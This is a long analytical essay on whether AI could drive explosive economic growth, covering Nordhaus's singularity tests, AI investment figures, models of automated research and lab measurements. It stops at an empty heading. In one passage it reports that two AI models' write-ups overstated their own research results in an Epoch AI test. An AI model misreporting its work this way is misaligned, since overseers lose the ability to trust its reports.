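His explanation holds up if we write it out. Let the value of computing to its buyer be *a* times the logarithm of *C*, the amount bought, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. The value of one more unit is then *a/C*. The buyer keeps buying until this equals the price *p*, which gives

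*pC = a*

Spending on computing, *pC*, equals *a* at any price, so the price elasticity of demand is 1. If most uses of computing work this way, Kurzweil can be right that computing is getting cheaper but wrong about growth, even if the statistics are accurate.

In the same algebra, the value *a* applies to a particular set of uses, so new uses would upset the balance. A computer that learns to do a lawyer's or a driver's work, for example, gives people a new reason to spend money on computing. If computers keep gaining such uses quickly, spending on computing keeps rising. Kurzweil's best reply to Quiggin is therefore that machines with human abilities could take over nearly everything people now pay one another to do.

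In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post from 29 November, Quiggin (2026) wrote that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became a reality. Otherwise, he expected that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others mostly unchanged, and that investors would lose most of what they had spent on data centres. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text. Tokens are getting much cheaper and people are buying many more of them, but he doubted that demand was growing fast enough to bring in the expected revenue.

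The evidence so far is mixed. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Spending on data centres has also climbed steeply. These trends suggest an elasticity above 1 for now, but companies are building much of this capacity for customers they expect and do not yet have. The construction also raises GDP while it lasts, whether or not anyone ever makes good use of the computers.

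Quiggin was less careful about dates. When he republished his review on 19 October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), he gave it the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". OpenAI released its 722 AI-written papers on open mathematical problems that same month, and machines are already superhuman in parts of mathematics. He may have meant AI that beats people at everything, which doesn't exist yet. But fusion has missed its deadlines for decades, while AI has lately advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so twenty years now looks much too long to assume.

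This mistake does not undermine his economic argument, which mathematics illustrates well. The world spends very little on mathematical research, so even if machines made it a thousand times cheaper, the direct effect on GDP would be too small to see. A larger effect would require the new theorems to lead to better products elsewhere.

Quiggin published the review in response to a debate over *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas 2026), which combines great optimism about AI with modest GDP forecasts. Ben Moll and Alex Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding, and they link to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they consider growth of 4 or 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years than 10 percent or more. They argue that explosive growth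 requires people to keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines take over producing, which is also Quiggin's condition. They add that even 4 or 5 percent would be large, since an economy growing at 4.7 percent a year doubles in fifteen years.

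## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In 2015, long before Moll and Imas, the Yale economist William Nordhaus, best known for his work on climate change, circulated a paper on what it would take for cheap computing to make growth explode. He pointed out that rapid progress in computing implies nothing by itself about growth in the whole economy, because consumers need food as well as information, and factories also need labour, energy and raw materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other things. Growth speeds up if information replaces them easily, but otherwise better computers eventually stop making a difference.

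He revised the paper as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) and published it in an economics journal under the same title (Nordhaus, 2021). He concludes that the economic singularity is not near.

### Why one number decides the outcome

Economists often describe how labour and capital combine with this formula:

Y = [½Lʳ + ½Kʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital, which here is mainly computers and software. Capital is measured by what it can do, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. When σ is exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = √(LK).

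Suppose labour stays at 1 while capital rises from 1 to 1,000. In every row, output starts at 1 and capital starts with half of the income.

| σ | Output | Capital share | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 4 times |
| 1 | 32 | 50% | 32 times |
| 1.25 | 96 | 80% | 38 times |
| 2 | 266 | 97% | 16 times |

With σ at 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/L + 1/K). If L is fixed at 1, output can only approach 2 as capital grows, because 1/K approaches zero. A shop with one cashier likewise gains little from buying a thousand tills. As capital grows, almost all the income goes to labour because it is the scarce input.

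When σ is above 1, r is positive and Kʳ grows without limit, so the labour term matters less and less. At σ = 1.25, output approaches one thirty-second of K even if nobody works. Growth speeds up as capital's share rises, even if machines improve no faster, because a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by capital's share of 1 percent. If capital grows 10 percent a year, it adds 5 percentage points to output growth when its share is half and 8 points when its share is 80 percent.

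Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share of income almost disappears. This is more optimistic than Ford's forecast, but it depends on labour and capital being imperfect substitutes. Nordhaus illustrates the exception with "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand in the nineteenth century. That demand vanished when adding machines could do exactly the same job.

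### Two routes to faster growth

Nordhaus distinguishes two ways information could come to dominate the economy. One is through what people buy. As with Quiggin's knife-edge, growth rises if people spend a larger share of their income on information as it gets cheaper, and falls if they spend a smaller share.

This demand-side effect can raise growth a lot, but only up to the growth rate of the fastest-growing sector, and it starts slowly. Nordhaus starts with computers at 2 percent of consumer spending and assumes that their prices fall 10 percent a year relative to other goods, with an elasticity of 1.25. After ten years, their share of spending has risen to 2.6 percent, close to what happened after 2000, and growth has risen by 0.06 percentage points.

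Nordhaus also looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology gained share, but too little to change the total much.

The supply-side route has no such ceiling, because people can use information capital to produce more information capital. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, machines that improve by 10 percent a year, and σ at 1.25. Little seems to change for decades. By the time the capital share reaches 80 percent, output is growing about 20 percent a year, and after about 70 years its growth rate exceeds the range of his chart. By year 80, wages are growing 200 percent a year.

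Once labour hardly matters, his equation for the growth rate of output, *g*, is

g = h + s(Y/K)e^(ht)

Here *h* is the rate at which machines improve, *s* is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is the ratio of output to capital at *t* = 0, with *t* measured in years. K counts machines without adjusting for quality. At 10 percent improvement a year, the second term doubles every seven years. The result is double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's 2001 equation for knowledge of computing. Nordhaus's derivation uses ordinary economics and requires σ to be above 1.

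Earlier discussions lacked that condition. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but he did not expect productivity growth to rise greatly. Nordhaus replies that if computers could do this, productivity growth probably would rise greatly.

### The six tests

Nordhaus tested the supply-side route against American data and counted growth of 20 percent a year as the singularity. The six tests in the published article also appear in the 2017 revision, which is the source of the results in the table.

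| Prediction | Data | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ for capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies; private business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Fails; growth peaked in the 1950s | None |
| The capital share rises | National income, 1948–2015 | Passes; up almost half a point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
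| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960 | Fails; the ratio fell slowly | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Passes | More than a century away |
| Unmeasured progress in computing shows up as faster productivity growth in other industries | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Fails; no general acceleration | None |

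The most important test is also the least conclusive. Published estimates of σ ran from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. Nordhaus himself got 1.08 from one set of American data when he assumed that technical progress helps labour and capital equally, and 0.66 when he let it favour one of them. Values above and below 1 imply completely different futures. He also estimated how easily information capital replaces other capital, and found an elasticity above 1 for the period since 1929 but only 0.6 for computers between 2000 and 2015. These estimates compare one kind of capital with another, so they are little help in judging how easily capital replaces labour.

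The capital share passed its test, but Nordhaus could not say why it was rising. Other economists attributed the rise to housing and measurement errors, neither of which has much to do with computers. To get his date, he extended the recent trend until the share reached 80 percent. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the rise from about 40 percent takes 85 years. In his model the share follows an S-curve instead of a straight line, which raises the estimate only to about 90 years. The estimate depends more on the assumption that the pace of the early twenty-first century will continue.

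Nordhaus also tested for unmeasured progress. If statisticians badly underestimated how much the computers that airlines buy have improved, for example, airlines would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found that productivity grew 8 percent a year in the industry that makes computers and electronics, but he found no general jump in other industries.

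This test can't detect unmeasured gains that go straight to consumers, so Nordhaus estimated those separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 percent of GDP. He wrote that if statisticians understated the technology's improvement by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate productivity growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, ten times his, because 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent. A quarter of a point a year is a noticeable part of American productivity growth, but far too little to hide a singularity.

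### Could the tests miss it?

In a post titled *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that four of the six predictions in an early draft had the wrong sign and that the best estimates of σ were also below 1. (The draft's tests were slightly different. One was whether investment goods were getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate, and Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reported that they weren't.) Hanson added that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

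I think a wrong prediction may mean that the singularity is far away, or that it would arrive by a path the model doesn't describe. The capital-output test shows how easily a prediction can fail even when growth is explosive. In the example with σ at 1.25, capital rises a thousandfold while output rises 96-fold, so the ratio of capital to output goes from 1 to about 10. But the ratio can never exceed 32, and it eventually falls if we count machines without adjusting for their quality. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators based on the published article, leaves this test out because a fall in the ratio could also be a sign of explosive growth.

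A commenter in a forum discussion of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* raised a more basic objection, that if machine intelligence starts to improve itself only after crossing some threshold, earlier economic data could not reveal it. Nordhaus's data do predate the relevant machines. The capital stocks file in his published data and code (2021) was last saved in June 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT was released.

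σ describes the machines that exist, so better machines can change it. Under the formula, capital has to grow about four trillionfold to raise its share from 50 to 80 percent if σ is 1.05, about a thousandfold if σ is 1.25, and only 16-fold if σ is 2. At 10 percent growth a year, the last two take 73 and 29 years. An AI system that could do most office work would raise σ, and the increase could not be predicted from earlier data on capital and wages.

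Nordhaus has two good answers. First, he never said that the tests rule out a sudden change. In the introduction to the published article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he calls the conclusion "tentative" and offers the tests as a source of "early warning signs". Second, he meant the tests to be updated over time, and their finding of no acceleration was correct in 2014.

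He also argues that a threshold in intelligence need not be a threshold in the economy. For information to take over the economy, machines would have to "lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children", and do everything else that people are paid for. Someone would also have to build the robots and data centres, and that spending would appear in the investment figures before most of the output did. This argument is convincing against a singularity that arrives overnight but less so against one that takes five years, since better software can make existing chips more useful without new investment, and official statistics arrive late.

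Neither answer makes the extrapolated dates reliable. One date assumes that the capital share will keep rising at its pace since 2000, and the other that the share of information capital will keep rising as it did between 1960 and 2012, whereas Kurzweil expects progress to speed up. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argued that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out a later increase, and that many ordinary growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour well enough. He still took the missing early signs seriously but, according to a forum summary of his report, thought they counted mostly against explosive growth before 2050.

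### The tests in 2026

Brynjolfsson's group at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes the scoreboard that Nordhaus wanted, and updates its twelve indicators every month. The lab kept three of his tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped σ because nobody produces timely estimates of it, and unmeasured productivity because there is no regular source of data on it.

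| Evidence of explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

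The lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Productivity growth, the main symptom in Nordhaus's model, was about the same as in recent years.

The lab simulates how each indicator would have moved if its trend had stopped in 2010, and rates the evidence "strong" when the actual figure exceeds 95 percent of the simulations. An indicator can therefore earn this top rating just by continuing to rise at its old pace. The lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, and it describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical rise. These two are closely related to the two that passed in 2017, so on these measures the early years of generative AI have not changed the results much.

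The neutral ratings for electronics are more informative. For these, the lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. This share is flat or falling slightly for electronics. It would be 100 percent if machines made machines without human help, which is the loop that drives the explosive growth in Nordhaus's simulation. This makes it a more specific sign than the overall capital share, which can also rise because rents rise.

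Real interest rates should also rise before the growth arrives, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. This partly answers the complaint that economic data only describe the past. The rating changed only slightly, from neutral in the June version to mild in July, and heavy government borrowing can also raise rates. Phil Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in economy-wide data.

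### What AI investment implies

Investment has changed far more than anything else Nordhaus measured. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts put it at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The total was equivalent to 3.3 percent of US private fixed investment in 2022 and would reach about 19 percent in 2027, although some of the money is spent abroad. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, while telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s.

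Jessica and Jonathan Wachter asked how productive the companies must expect AI to be for this spending to make sense. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. In 2022 the companies were spending $155 billion, enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion. Suppose they expanded to a new level, T, in the first year and then maintained it for three more:

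2,452 = (T − 620) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × T

This gives a T of about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times the old level. In the model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so the AI sector must have become about 2.7 times as productive for the investment to break even.

They then allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a probability of one half.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by about 2030 | AI's share of output |
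|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the moderate scenario is several times Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. Their "singularity" scenario is milder than Nordhaus's. Growth averages less than 7 percent a year over the seven years from 2024. It might be much faster for a year or two near the end, but it would then fall back, whereas in Nordhaus's model it keeps rising.

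The authors chose probabilities of one half to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as estimates. They derive their long-run forecast, growth of about 7 percent a year, from share prices. Dividends on the main American share index are about 1 percent of its price, and they assume investors want a return of 8 percent, so dividends have to grow by 7 percent a year. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, and counting those payments would lower the implied growth rate.

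A larger difficulty is that the model adds AI's output to everyone else's. This treats the two as perfect substitutes, as though people would go on paying the same price for AI's output however much of it there was. Nordhaus's argument is about whether they would. The model allows for the possibility that growth could stall if AI and physical production need each other, but only through the chance that no further jumps occur.

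The investment figures also reflect what executives believe about AI, and those beliefs can be wrong. The Wachters mention the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, which companies laid for customers who didn't come. They add that companies competing for the same market may each invest in expectation of a share that they can't all win. Companies might also be investing too little, for instance to protect a monopoly, but I worry more that competition may lead them to invest too much.

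Still, the spending shows how fragile Nordhaus's dates are. By the Wachters' figures, AI equipment was 0.9 percent of American private capital in 2022 and will be about 2.5 percent in 2027. If it kept growing that fast relative to other capital, it would reach 80 percent in the early 2050s, whereas Nordhaus's dates are more than a century away. That extrapolation shouldn't be trusted either. If other capital stayed at today's level, just replacing worn-out AI equipment would then cost about $65 trillion a year, roughly twice the present American GDP, which would be unaffordable unless output had already grown explosively.

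## Could automated research make growth run away?

In Nordhaus's simulation, machines improve by 10 percent a year regardless of who or what improves them. Kurzweil expects that rate to rise, because better machines will do more of the research that leads to still better ones. In a 2019 chapter on AI and growth, the growth economists Aghion, Jones and Jones took up this idea, citing Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, and thought growth could explode if AI automated all production and all research. Most of the argument since then has been about what happens when machines can do only part of the work.

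### When ideas get harder to find

Most of the models start from one equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people who do research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people have already found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

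g = δR^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

If β is above zero, progress slows as technology advances, unless research effort keeps rising. The growth rate of technology (A) stays constant only when λ times the growth rate of research effort (R) equals β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, technology therefore grows at λ/β times the rate of research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls λ/β the "returns to research", following Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues.

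Kurzweil's 2001 model is a special case in which knowledge of computing grows in proportion to the product of spending and existing knowledge. This makes λ and φ both 1 and β zero, so ideas never get harder to find. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti set β at 3 for the American economy, based on the work of Bloom's group. At that value, each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the one before, an example of what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake.

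Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so R rises in proportion to A, and each doubling of software quality doubles the pace of research. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes fifteen months and the third nearly nineteen, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The dividing line is a factor of two, which corresponds to returns to research of 1.

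So automating research makes progress run away only if the returns are also above 1, a case that Davidson calls a "software-only singularity". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* found that the returns for software may be high enough, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gave about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that software research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, either of which could run short.

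Partial automation works differently. Let machines do a share *a* of the research tasks while people do the rest, and let human effort grow at a rate *n*. If the two kinds of work combine as R = H^(1−a) A^a, where H is human effort, research effort grows at (1 − a)n + ag. Writing *r* for the returns to research, steady growth requires

g = r[(1 − a)n + ag], which gives g = r(1 − a)n / (1 − ar)

The table assumes returns of 1.5 and human effort that grows 4 percent a year.

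| Share of research tasks automated | Steady growth of technology |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% a year |
| 25% | 7.2% a year |
| 50% | 12% a year |
| 60% | 24% a year |
| 67% or more | None; growth keeps accelerating |

Automating the first half of the research speeds it up much less than automating the next tenth. A lab could therefore automate a lot of its research, see only a modest speed-up, and still be close to the threshold for runaway growth. The formula also assumes that the machines' work can make up for any slowness in the human part, and most of the dispute is about whether it can.

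### Feedback between software and chips

Software is only one of the technologies that AI could improve. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. The paper's January version puts the threshold for explosive growth at about 13 percent of tasks automated.

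This seems far too low beside the two thirds in the table, but a simplified version of their network shows how it can happen. Suppose machines do the same share *a* of the research on software and on chips, and that the work they can do depends on software quality multiplied by chip quality. Each technology then benefits from progress in both, and growth accelerates when

a × (returns in software + returns in chips) > 1

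Bloom and colleagues' estimates for semiconductors imply returns of about 5, because chip research has got harder much more slowly than research in the economy as a whole. If software has returns of 1, total returns are about 6 and the threshold is about one sixth, or 17 percent. A threshold of 13 percent corresponds to total returns of about 7.7. Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research, which lowers the threshold further.

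Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' revised version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), includes an example that looks more like the present, in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. The simulation reaches what they call a singularity, with growth going to infinity, within six years. In the simplified version above, the 5 percent matters because chips have such high returns. It adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, to the strength of the feedback, so software needs returns of only 0.75 instead of 1.

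Forethought considers two loops besides the one in software. It puts the chance that better chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself at about 65 percent, and the chance that producing more chips could do so at about 80 percent. The last figure is the highest because building more of the same chips doesn't require new ideas. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. They find that machines able to build more machines would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automated research alone might not. This is awkward for Kurzweil's thesis because he puts intelligence ahead of factories.

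The 13 percent figure depends on a large assumption in the January version, that research has no bottlenecks. In the formula R = H^(1−a) A^a, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so if machines became infinitely good at 13 percent of the tasks, research as a whole would become infinitely productive, even if people did the other 87 percent no faster than before. That can't be true of a laboratory where every result has to wait for an experiment. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no change in the other tasks, infinite productivity in 13 percent of them would give research output a one-time increase of 15 percent.

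The revised version answers that bottlenecks "do not overturn the result if task automation advances sufficiently fast". This makes sense, because a task stops being a bottleneck once a machine can do it. But the result then depends on automation continuing to advance fast enough until very little human work is left, rather than on reaching a threshold that a lab might cross in a year or two.

### What infinite software would be worth

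The best-known case for restrained expectations comes from Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that automating intelligence could raise growth. But he points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices, which are large grids of numbers, at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

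Jones's standard example is software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Suppose the elasticity between software and everything else is 0.5, so that they are strong complements. If software tasks become *x* times as productive and nothing else changes, output becomes

Y = 1 / (0.02/x + 0.98)

If output starts at 1, doubling the productivity of software raises output to 1.010, and a tenfold increase raises it to 1.018. Infinitely productive software would raise it to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. In the same way, eliminating a two-minute walk from a 100-minute journey would still leave 98 minutes of travel.

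For other elasticities σ, and for tasks that account for a share *s* of output, Jones and Tonetti's formula is

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times its starting level output reaches when the automated tasks become infinitely productive.

| Tasks automated, as a share of output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
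| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In slides for a May talk with the same title as his essay, Jones gives the gain from infinite software as 2 percent, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their calibration, which gives 0.9 percent. The choice of elasticity hardly matters for software, where both gains are tiny, but it matters a great deal for the last few tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the essay as published in the summer gives a gain of 19 percent from automating half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

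These examples understate the gain in one respect, because they assume that displaced workers produce nothing instead of moving to other tasks. In the second row, at an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 19 percent when machines do all cognitive work, which is half of what people are paid for. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent. Retraining analysts as electricians, for example, would take a long time, so the actual gain is probably somewhere between the two.

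### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

The software example reveals little about the long run, in which machines keep taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti modeled this process and fitted the model to American data since 1950. To measure the pace of automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list an industry's essential tasks and estimate how much of each was automated over time. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimated that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

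They conclude that productivity in a task grows much faster once machines take over from people, by 3.6 percentage points a year for private business as a whole. Most of the benefit of automation comes from this faster growth, because a company switches to a machine when the machine costs about as much as the worker, and so gains little at first. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. The 3.6-point estimate is sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If automation advanced only half as fast as its answers indicate, the estimate falls to 0.1 points.

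In the model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti calibrate it in two ways. The first assumes that the historical trends of American business continue, and the second assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machine and human productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
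| Rate at which the set of human tasks shrinks at first | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth of income per person at first | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

If research spending rises by 1 percent, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, the feedback between research and income fades and growth settles at a steady rate, but when Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last. With Φ at 2.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2 percent, income in a simple equation of this kind reaches infinity in 1/(1.06 × 0.042) years, or about 23. In the full model it takes about 40 years, until shortly before 2060, because the tasks people still do slow growth. If people must do some tasks forever, growth eventually falls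 to the rate at which they get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

In the cautious calibration, Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 above which growth eventually explodes. Φ depends on capital's long-run share of income, which the March version puts at 0.36. But the formula and parameters printed beside this figure give 1/(3.46 × 0.7), or 0.41, which would raise Φ to 1.13. Growth would then eventually explode even in the cautious case. The draft is marked preliminary, and one of the printed parameters may be wrong. The mismatch makes little difference to the next few decades, because growth changes very slowly when Φ is this close to 1, whether above or below it. Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation leaves incomes in 2060 only 13 percent above the old trend.

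Their dates for explosive growth have changed with their assumptions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk in which explosive growth was possible but 75 years away. By the end of March, the computer calibration put it before 2060. In Jones's slides from May, where the same case is called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent instead of nearly 10, a rate that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040. The fast case begins in 2020, so part of it can already be compared with what has happened. In that case, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, but American productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so the economy looks much more like the cautious case so far.

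### Coey's objections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (11 March 2026), Dominic Coey criticised the calibration before the version with these results appeared. He accepted it as a way of measuring past automation, but thought that more than 40 years of data could not show what had changed in the last three to five years. He suggested that AI might alter the ideas equation, raising φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and λ by helping them avoid unpromising research. Parameters that economists treat as fixed would then depend on the technology they are trying to forecast.

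He also pointed out that Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever task is holding them back. They do, but they had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the historical data already include its effects. Jones and Tonetti even assume that machines next take over the tasks where labour is unusually expensive.

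A more serious problem is that a single stock of ideas can't represent AI that improves AI, because an idea for a better training method counts the same as one for a better plough. Jones and Tonetti's β of 3 describes the whole economy, whereas β for chips is about 0.2. If AI research resembles chips more than the average industry, a model with only the average will miss an acceleration that begins in AI research. Davidson and colleagues keep the sectors separate, which is the main advantage of their approach.

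Coey suggested adding "digital labour" that companies can expand by investing in it. This would change less than he implies, because machines in the existing model are already perfect substitutes for people in any task they can do, and the outcome depends on how many tasks that is. Coey acknowledged that suggesting extensions is "vastly easier" than building models with them, and that he had not built one.

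The blogger at Bayesian Investor attributes the disagreement almost entirely to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti's slower case implies the 2040s or later, while the blogger expects it around 2030, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger says robots are now limited mainly by ordinary hardware engineering. But the evidence in the post is mostly about cognitive tasks, and the claim that the same trend applies to physical tasks needs much more support.

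### What the labs have measured

In both camps' formulas, growth depends on how fast the set of human tasks shrinks. If it shrinks by *x* percent a year, growth rises by about x/(1 − σ) percentage points in Jones and Tonetti's model. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year and an elasticity σ of 0.3, the increase is 2.4 points. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks every year, income would more than double annually, despite the weak links.

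OpenAI published the most direct evidence in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Its staff give research tasks to AI agents, and the company estimated what share the agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The share they did not finish alone fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, and at that pace it would fall by nearly half in a year. That is more than ten times as fast as even the computer-industry calibration.

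The comparison overstates the ability of OpenAI's agents, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep some of the hardest. An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time hasn't automated a task in Jones and Tonetti's sense, because someone still has to check which attempts worked. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. The tasks that remain slow may soon take up most of a researcher's day.

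OpenAI's leaders nevertheless treat the acceleration as real. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A company gains little by asking for limits on its own product, so his statement deserves some weight, although it isn't a measurement.

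In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

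AI may have contributed to progress even though the index held steady, so this may not be the clear case of weak links it appears to be. If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to grow just to keep progress constant, and AI may have supplied some of that growth. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed within a few weeks, but it is at least as likely that he was describing AI's contribution, while the October report covered the change in speed.

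Having good ideas is the task that matters most to the ideas equation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated the results, so a person would also have had to check them. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, and their results are hard to interpret because they had already seen the method.

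For now, Epoch's result supports Jones, because faster experiments are less useful if people still have to supply most of the ideas worth testing. But one invention is a small sample, and a model that can't match a good new idea may still find many minor improvements.

Outside the labs, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. MIT Sloan's September article on the results, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, added that downloads had not risen to match. AI made writing code much faster but apparently did not do the same for deciding what to build, testing it or persuading people to use it.

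### The Anthropic scenarios

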